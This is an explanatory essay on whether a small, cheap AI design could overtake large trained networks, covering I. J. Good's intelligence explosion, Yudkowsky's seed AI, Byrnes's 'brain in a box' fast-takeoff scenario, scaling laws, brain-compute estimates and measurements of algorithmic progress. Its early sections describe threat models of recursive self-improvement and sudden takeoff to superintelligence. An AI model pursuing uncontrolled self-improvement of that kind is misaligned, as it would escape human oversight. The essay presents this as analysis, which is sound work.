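# Whether compact, insight-driven AI designs could still displace large trained networks

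## What a compact AI design is, and what large trained networks are

A compact AI design is an AI system that gets its abilities from a few ideas and needs little computing power. Nobody has built one that matches today's best AI, and perhaps nobody can. The systems people use, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are large trained networks, which get their abilities by adjusting billions of numbers or more on huge amounts of data. Some researchers still expect a much smaller system to overtake them once somebody has the right insight, an expectation decades older than the networks' success.

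### The program that improves itself

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this loop, in which AI improves the design of AI and its successors improve it further, recursive self-improvement.

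Nearly forty years later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave the loop a starting point, a "seed AI" designed from the outset to understand and modify itself. He compared it with human culture, which grows faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, while the brains that do the work stay much the same. In a seed AI, every gain would also improve the program that produces the gains.

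These ideas led to a scenario that was common in discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who still believes most of it, retells it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). A small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement", which runs on very little computing power and rewrites itself, going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, and this one would be extremely fast. The economist Robin Hanson argued against the scenario in a long exchange with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to advance through many separate contributions from many places, so that no single project would leave everyone else behind. Patel (2026), in the notes to the interview *Noam Brown*, dates their live debate to 2011, a year before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced much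 of the field to take neural networks seriously.

The basement scenario fits the two founding texts less well than its reputation suggests. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", to cost an enormous amount, and to learn from reward and punishment as a child does. One rough estimate in the paper is a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. The only suggestion of compactness is an aside that reliable components might need fewer operations than the brain uses. Yudkowsky was blunter, and blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He argued that a mind needs many interdependent parts, and that even a primitive one needs a good deal of design. He also expected human programmers to dominate the early stages entirely, because a weak AI is as bad at improving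 itself as it is at everything else. Good and Yudkowsky both argued for a loop of self-improvement, but neither argued that a short program would be enough to start it.

### The simple rule with a great deal of data

A different picture prevailed, in some ways closer to Good's. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a fixed function. The weights are random at first, so the output is useless, and training is the process of finding better weights.

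A large language model (LLM) is a large trained network that first learns by predicting text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is near 0. The training program uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to lower the loss, nudges all the weights slightly at once, and moves on to more text. This is a form of imitation learning, which means learning to produce what humans produced in the same situation.

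The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss from the first stage measures how well the raw model compresses text, while reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

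The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into a system. For the first stage there is a handy approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the network makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six operations per weight per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

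Why would anyone spend that much? Because the return is predictable. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Kaplan published scaling laws for language models, which describe how the loss falls as compute rises. The curve was a power law, with loss proportional to about $C^{-0.05}$ when model size and data grow in step. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by around 11 percent. That sounds like a poor bargain, but the trend held over many orders of magnitude, and the modest drops in loss came with large gains in what the models could do. OpenAI went on buying them, as the figures that Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, gives for its models show:

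| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10²⁷ |

However, a scaling law applies only to a particular kind of algorithm. Byrnes points out that the 2020 paper drew separate curves for transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformers generally did better with the same compute. So the table records what OpenAI spent with the methods it had, not the minimum that intelligence requires.

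### Four properties that come apart

The program in the basement had four attractive properties. It was short to describe, and it took little compute to train and run. It was legible, which means built so that people can read what each part does and why. It could also improve itself. These properties tend to go together because a short program is easier to read, a program that can read its own parts has a better chance of redesigning them, and it can try many redesigns if each trial takes little compute. But there are existing systems that are exceptions to all of these tendencies.

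Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs, in 2017. Its algorithm is short. In 2022, Mary Phuong and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind wrote it out in precise pseudocode in a guide of about sixteen pages, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy's teaching version defines a GPT model in around 300 lines of code. Anyone who programs can follow it in a few days. By contrast, the weights of GPT-3, a trained transformer, fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training, rather than a programmer, set these weights, and nobody can inspect them and explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers have made real progress in identifying some of the concepts and small mechanisms inside such networks, but they are still far from understanding a whole network.

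"Short to describe" can apply to the procedure that builds an AI system or to the finished system. The recipe for an LLM is short, but the finished LLM is huge, expensive and mostly opaque. Similarly, a prediction that intelligence has a simple core could mean a simple mind or a simple procedure that grows a complicated one. The field already has such a procedure, but it lacks an inexpensive one that works as well.

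The human brain may be in the same position. Yudkowsky put the DNA that specifies a human at 750 megabytes, far less than GPT-3's weights, while the brain that grows from it has some hundred trillion connections. Byrnes bases the case for a new kind of AI on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He uses the term "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a future AI that works by the brain's main learning principles. But brains are hard to understand, and Byrnes notes that after decades of work, dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another. An AI built on the same principles could have a short description and need little computing power to run, yet still fill up with learned connections that nobody understands. A compact design alone therefore doesn't show that the AI would be easier to check.

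A system can also be legible without being short. In Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, people spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, as millions of statements in a formal language. A person can read any one of them, but the system as a whole is not very capable by current standards.

Of the properties in the bundle, self-improvement is the least tied to the others. Lenat's earlier program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb on the computers of around 1980, and no intelligence explosion followed. An LLM does not need to read its own weights to help build a better LLM. It can write training code, suggest a change to the algorithm and run the test, as a human engineer would, and a new training run then produces the better model. If better algorithms alone drove accelerating progress in this way, with no growth in the stock of chips, that would be a software intelligence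 explosion, and it could happen with systems that are large, expensive and unreadable. Conversely, Byrnes does not think a very fast takeoff requires self-improvement, because a sufficiently good and cheap learning algorithm might reach superintelligence after very little further work by its human inventors.

A "compact design" here means only one that is short and needs little compute. Whether such a design would also be legible or self-improving is an open question in each case.

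### What a compact design would have to beat

As of late 2026, large trained networks set a high bar. In September OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 cooperating AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By Patel's account it took 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, which Patel equates to about 4,000 years of one person's working thought. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on a broad index of AI ability. Training such systems takes a great deal of compute. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. GPT-6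 Astra's training compute totals almost 10²⁷ FLOP, which is at or near the highest publicly known figure. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to that post that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the very largest may have used more.

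Today's large networks therefore take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Byrnes guesses, based on opinions about what the brain computes, that the right algorithm could reach human level with a thousand times less training compute than LLMs were using in 2022. Taking GPT-3.5 as the 2022 model, that is about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of what went into GPT-2 and nearly 400,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra. A good gaming graphics card, at very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, could do that much computation in about ten months. Training Astra with a tenth of the compute would be a major advance for any laboratory, but it would still take tens of thousands of times more than Byrnes's guess.

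The compute used to run a model is counted separately from the compute used to train it. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight in use. If OpenAI's mathematical agents used a trillion weights per token, which is only a round guess, their 88 hours of work took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### What would count as displacement

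The plainest case is replacement, in which somebody uses a small fraction of the usual compute to train a system that matches or outperforms the best LLMs, and developers stop building LLMs as a result. This is the outcome in the basement scenario. It would also leave a compute overhang, meaning chips already installed that a new, more efficient algorithm could use immediately.

A good idea may instead end up inside the large networks. Compute-equivalent gain measures how many times less compute a new algorithm needs to match the old one's result. A laboratory that finds a gain of ten can train its old model with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute to train a much better one, and competition pushes it toward the better model. Nesov guesses from the companies' published loss curves that methods new in 2026 give a gain of about three, and the companies still plan bigger training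 runs. Large networks are most likely to absorb a scale-dependent improvement, an algorithm whose gain grows with the amount of compute, because they benefit from it most. A real insight of this kind replaces the old algorithm, but the large data centers stay in use.

LLMs now do some AI research, and one of them might discover the compact design that makes LLMs obsolete. Byrnes doubts it, and expects them to help the way software libraries and search engines do. Byrnes also doubts that it would matter much, since the world after such a discovery would be the same whoever made it. That seems right about the algorithm itself but less right about the path to it. If the discovery requires a large network, the companies that own such networks, rather than a small independent team, will probably have the design first, along with the chips to run it.

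## What the brain shows about how little might suffice

The human brain is the closest thing to a working example of a compact design. It runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train an LLM. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes bases the case for a new kind of AI on this example. Much of the disagreement about compact designs is over how much the example proves.

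### The argument from the cortex

The cortex handles vision, language, planning and much else, yet it looks similar everywhere. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. On this view, the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections, and what a patch ends up doing depends largely on the signals it receives. Evidence for this comes from ferrets. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted newborn ferrets' visual input to the region that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets could use the region to see. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell also treats patches of cortex as generic, though he disagrees with Byrnes about how far AI can improve on the brain.

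Even if the cortex isn't uniform, the human genome is too small to list what an adult brain knows. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. If each can hold about five bits, as some measurements suggest, their total capacity is around 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must instead contain much shorter instructions for growing a brain that learns.

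Byrnes adds that this one design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these has much to do with survival on the African savannah. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and people can take up new trades without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. Neuroscientists haven't found it either. If they had a correct and complete theory of the cortex, programmers could write software that does what the cortex does, but the simulations based on existing theories are toys.

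The argument moves a little too quickly from one brain to rockets. People with essentially modern brains lived for a very long time before anyone farmed, and no individual ever invented a rocket from nothing. That took a large population passing on what it learned for thousands of years. Byrnes has a partial answer in Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. But they also worked as a group, so the example shows what many such learners can do together, and any count of one person's lifetime leaves some of that out.

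The long failure to find a simple core is weak evidence that none exists, though it isn't evidence that one does. In 2025 Byrnes compared the search to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had by then failed to prove for more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof that is very hard to find may still be short and elegant.

### Counting operations

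In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how much computing the brain does. The most developed one counts spikes, the electrical pulses that nerve cells send to their synapses. The brain has about 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many older estimates used 100, but by one calculation, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per cell would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

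In the simplest model, a spike adds one number (the strength of the synapse) to the voltage of the receiving cell. That is one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, to cover learning and other processes that the simple model leaves out:

$$(10^{13}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{spikes/s}) \times (1\text{ to }100\ \text{FLOP per spike}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. The brain's power use provides a rough check on the upper figure. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

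These estimates are rough. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that the experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned toward low estimates. Simulating more of the biology takes far more computation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second for a molecular simulation of the whole brain, but much of what goes on in a cell may have nothing to do with thinking. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better bridge would need fewer.

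A brain learns as it runs, so a lifetime of running is the natural counterpart of a training run. There are about 10⁹ seconds in 32 years, and 10¹⁵ operations per second for that long comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Rounding the training compute of GPT-6 Astra up to 10²⁷ FLOP gives this comparison:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Where the figure stands | FLOP in 32 years | Lifetimes in Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
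| 10¹³ | Low end of the range | 10²² | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 10²³ | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the range | 10²⁶ | 10 |

Even at the high end, OpenAI used about ten times as many operations on Astra as a brain performs in 32 years. Some of the excess is due to breadth, since Astra covers far more subjects than any person does. The largest known data center could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour at 40 percent of its peak speed. If an algorithm as good as the brain's existed and ran well on those chips, computing power would not be the obstacle.

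The gap in energy use is even larger, but it combines differences in energy efficiency, which is the number of operations per joule, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a system learns or achieves per operation. In 32 years a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in half a year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s would take at least 190 million kilowatt-hours, about 35,000 times as much. A factor of 1,000 comes from doing more operations, and a factor of 35 from using more energy on each. Better chips can reduce the factor of 35, but reducing the factor of 1,000 takes a better algorithm, which a compact design would have to supply.

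### One gaming card

Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics processor) is enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch, which is far below 10²⁴ FLOP. *Foom & Doom 1* does not defend this number, but Byrnes explains the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There, Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann. That probability is for about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient.

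Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation but uses the lower counts of synapses and spikes, and allows one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes then suggests that the true requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower still, because a programmer who understands an algorithm doesn't need to simulate the cells that run it. The Super Nintendo, for example, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Software that imitated it well enough to play games had run on 25-megahertz machines, but one programmer's attempt at a perfectly faithful imitation struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the console. The principle is sound, but the size of the reduction for brains is unknown, and Byrnes admits to offering the factor of 100 without justification.

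Memory is a harder problem. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes, and a network with one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would need 100 terabytes. Byrnes answers that the synapses store very little. If a tenth of the cortex holds about the same kind of knowledge as an LLM from 2022, and that knowledge compresses to 10¹⁰ bits, then the whole cortex holds around 10 gigabytes. After a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024. Byrnes kept the same odds, although that much memory doesn't fit on the card. Byrnes also conceded that a learning system needs much more capacity than it finally uses, because it has to track many hypotheses that turn out to be false. This is a bigger problem for training on one card than for running a finished system there.

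On training, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky has suggested that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million, but Byrnes expects it to be closer to 20 for brain-like AI. If the thousandfold saving in *Foom & Doom 1* is measured from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, training would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed given above, a 4090 would need more than seven years for that. Ten H100s, roughly what Byrnes expects researchers to use, could do it in a little over three weeks, so the single card is in effect shorthand for "very little hardware".

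Cannell objects that counting operations makes a GPU look more suitable than it is. GPUs are fast when they work on dense blocks of numbers, whereas only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell treats the brain's 10¹⁴ operations per second as equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ on a GPU, and estimates that training a human-level network takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Holding a brain-sized network in memory would also take about 1,000 GPUs, although those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies at once.

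Cannell's estimate is very low by present standards, so it hurts Byrnes's position less than it might seem to. According to *Brain Efficiency*, anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model on those 1,000 GPUs in about a month for around a million dollars. A startup could easily afford that, though someone working in a basement could not. Astra's training took 10 to 1,000 times more FLOP than Cannell's range. So although Cannell argues that the brain leaves little room for improvement, the estimate implies that today's networks are much less efficient than the brain.

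### The search that evolution has already done

Counting only the computation a brain performs after birth leaves out the evolution that produced it. Ajeya Cotra, who used Carlsmith's work in a forecast of AI progress, estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If researchers had to repeat evolution's search, they would need far more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime.

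The size of the genome does not settle this, because a brain can have a short description that is extremely hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, yet guessing it takes around 10³⁸ attempts. DNA does not have enough room to store the finished weights of a trained brain, which rules out the version of the objection that says evolution did the equivalent of training an LLM and children inherit the result. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure the error a learner tries to reduce. These could be short and still have taken a very long search to find.

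Cannell goes further in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, concluding that a design many orders of magnitude better than neural networks would have to sit in some rare region of the design space that both evolution and human researchers missed. Cannell argues that evolution explored circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in separate lineages, and that human researchers then rediscovered the same solution.

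But Byrnes claims that evolution found the design and researchers have not, so the argument depends on whether today's networks are the same solution evolution found. Evolution was also an inefficient search in some respects. It proceeded by small changes, got little information from each life and death, and never selected for the ability to do physics. Engineers can test an idea in an afternoon and study a finished brain while they work. Byrnes expects that a small team could find the remaining settings by trial and error. That may be right, but nothing in the biology shows it, and we have no good way to turn 10⁴¹ into an estimate of what a human search would require.

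### Words, pixels and prior knowledge

The brain's largest advantage seems to be how little data it needs. Patel estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much and possibly closer to a million times.

Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends around 10 million bits per second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by age 12, so one retina sends about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in that time. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received more than ten times as much data as the LLM.

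People who have been blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. If vision supplies roughly 99 percent of sensory data, a blind child gets about 2 × 10¹³ bits, an eighth of what is in an LLM's training text. So the quantity of sensory data can't be what makes people learn quickly. Its quality may matter more. A child can pick up objects and ask questions when something is confusing, while an LLM in its first stage of training reads whatever text comes next.

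Prior knowledge also explains part of the gap. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then disguised its ladders, keys, monsters and other objects so that players couldn't recognize them. The time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. An adult learning a game, or a teenager learning to drive, draws on years of earlier learning, so it is unfair to compare them with a network that starts from random weights. A trained LLM can likewise pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

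Patel answers that even trained models need far too much help with each new skill. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and grading schemes for a single kind of office work, whereas no educated person needs 100 professors to learn another programming language. Even counting all 16 years of a teenager's life as training for driving, Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more. Byrnes similarly argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of assorted experience.

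Perhaps the brain learns quickly because it is so big. A 2022 paper from DeepMind, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, fitted an LLM's loss $L$ to its number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A bigger model reduces only the middle term. When a developer has divided compute between size and data in the best way, the middle term equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the last one. With an infinitely large model the middle term disappears, and the last one can grow to fill the space. The data needed for the same loss then falls by a factor of

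$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx \left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten, far short of 50,000, and concludes that humans are on a different curve. But the formula assumes the usual way of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen proposes that the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns in very large steps from a small and varied set of data, and that artificial networks might generalize more like people if developers trained them that way. If this hypothesis is right, the missing piece is a method of training very large networks.

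Saving data doesn't always save compute. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, reached human level on Atari games with two hours of play, but Cannell points out that it went through a huge number of imagined positions to do so. In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in its training set. The new text gave up to about 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much original data, but writing it took extra computation. Some methods do save both. In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on patterns from simple simulated grids, and it then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, though this gain is tiny compared with the gap. An AI that learned from as few words as a child might still need a data center, so Byrnes bases the hardware estimate mainly on the brain's operations rather than its data.

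### Whether the brain is near its limits

In *Brain Efficiency* Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a device of its size. The physics of erasing bits sets a minimum energy for each signal. From this Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and the arithmetic at the synapses needs about the same. The brain actually uses about 10 watts on Cannell's figures. If there is little efficiency left to gain, AI should reach human level only as chips approach their own physical limits, and it should not far exceed that level soon afterward.

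Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that a millionfold improvement would leave about one electron volt for each synaptic operation, too little for ordinary hardware to work reliably. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in theory use less energy, but nobody knows how to build a practical one.

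In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that energy use reveals much about computation. An axon, the fiber that carries a spike, for example, burns energy along its whole length just to move one bit from place to place, which involves no computation. Energy is also a small part of the cost of AI. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would need perhaps $20 of electricity an hour, which is cheap compared with hiring a good scientist.

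More importantly, a device can be energy-efficient and still run very inefficient algorithms. A person might take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain performs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in that minute, while a processor needs only a few. Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at tasks like this, which it didn't evolve to do. Chess is similar. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has observed that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat any human. He thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it isn't clear how much better.

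*Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out software, and Cannell agrees in the later essay that most of the uncertainty about a sudden large gain is in software. So the physics could be entirely correct without ruling out an algorithm that needs far fewer operations. Cannell's case against such an algorithm rests on the argument from evolution and the success of neural networks.

### Whether researchers already have the algorithm

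Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, has written that machine learning has already revealed many of the secrets of the cortex. His claim has some support, since networks trained on ordinary photographs develop edge detectors in their early layers, much like those in the first visual area of the cortex. Several newer kinds of language model, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as the transformer, though they work differently. Their similar performance suggests that the details of the design matter less than the scale. But it would also be expected if all these models, including the transformer, shared the same flaw, since they learn from the same kind of text in the same way.

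Byrnes replies that brains keep learning throughout life, that they don't learn by imitation in the way LLMs do, and that the cortex is wired nothing like the layers of a transformer. An intermediate view is that the cortex may do much the same job as an LLM, building a model that predicts the world, and that LLMs may lack a counterpart to the older structures beneath it, which handle reward and the choice of actions. In that case, the missing insight would add to large networks instead of replacing them.

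Events since 2025 have favored Millidge's side. Byrnes argued that year that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them. LLMs have since exceeded that ceiling in mathematics, most visibly with the Navier–Stokes problem. They used vastly more text and computation than any mathematician does, so a much more efficient way of learning could still exist. But it is now harder to argue that large networks lack something essential for discovering anything new.

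### From a working brain to a working design

The brain is a physical system that can learn language, science and engineering on 20 watts from a small amount of text, starting from genetic instructions that contain less data than many video games. Human-level intelligence therefore does not inherently require a data center.

The brain's existence does not prove that people can find its design. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A simple idea can also take a lot of work to turn into something useful. In a reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic remarks that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, but that getting from that core to today's models took many years of research.

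The brain also doesn't prove that the design would suit existing chips. A synapse stores a number and computes with it in the same place, whereas a GPU has to fetch its numbers from separate memory. Cannell estimates that fetching every connection of a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts for the data movement alone. Byrnes would say that most of them don't need to be fetched, because most of what a person knows is not in use at any given moment. Which of them is right depends on the algorithm, which is still unknown.

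The best evidence on whether people could read such a system is discouraging. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They could record every signal and disable any part, and engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked. The methods revealed interesting patterns, but not how the chip processes information.

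## How much efficiency better algorithms have gained so far

The brain's example suggests that much better learning algorithms are possible, but it doesn't show how fast people find them. Researchers have been improving language models for more than a decade, and several groups have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger computers. The most commonly quoted estimate is that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If this held for training runs of every size, a compact design would need no special insight, because ten years of ordinary progress would cut the compute needed to match today's best model by a factor of about 30,000. More recent experiments suggest that it doesn't hold, and that most of the measured gain appears only in large training runs.

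### Estimates from published models

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard collections of text. The group then took the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's loss from its number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$, and added the calendar year $Y$. In their version, a newer model behaves as if it had more weights and more data than it really has:

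$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly growth rates that best fit the data. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the sum of the two rates is the growth in "effective compute" due to better algorithms. In the preferred fit, this contribution doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often date this figure from 2012, when the dataset begins. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period as the gain, so even on this estimate larger computers contributed more than better algorithms.

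Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no example of even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warn that their work is not compelling evidence that an extremely small model with every modern improvement could match a large one.

Loss on a few old collections of text is also a narrow measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which can compare two models that never took the same test. To separate algorithms from compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same recipe at four sizes, so any difference in capability came from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The best models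 improved by a further 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. The answer depends heavily on the Llama generation used for the comparison, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, has since offered a higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that the gain is around tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, suggests an even higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. This figure measures how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier model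 already had, which is easier than reaching it first.

### Why these estimates are unreliable

All of these figures come from models that companies and universities happened to train, and better algorithms arrived in the same years as much bigger budgets, which makes their effects hard to separate. Fitting a trend to only a few models can also mislead, as Epoch AI illustrates with GPT-5 and Grok 4, a model from xAI with similar scores. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

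A subtler problem is that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) imagines a company whose algorithms are so good that it can release the best model on the market with a modest dataset, so it has no reason to pay for more data. Because the record then contains models that did well with little data, a statistical fit understates how much data helps. It attributes the rest of the improvement to the passage of time, which is its measure of better algorithms.

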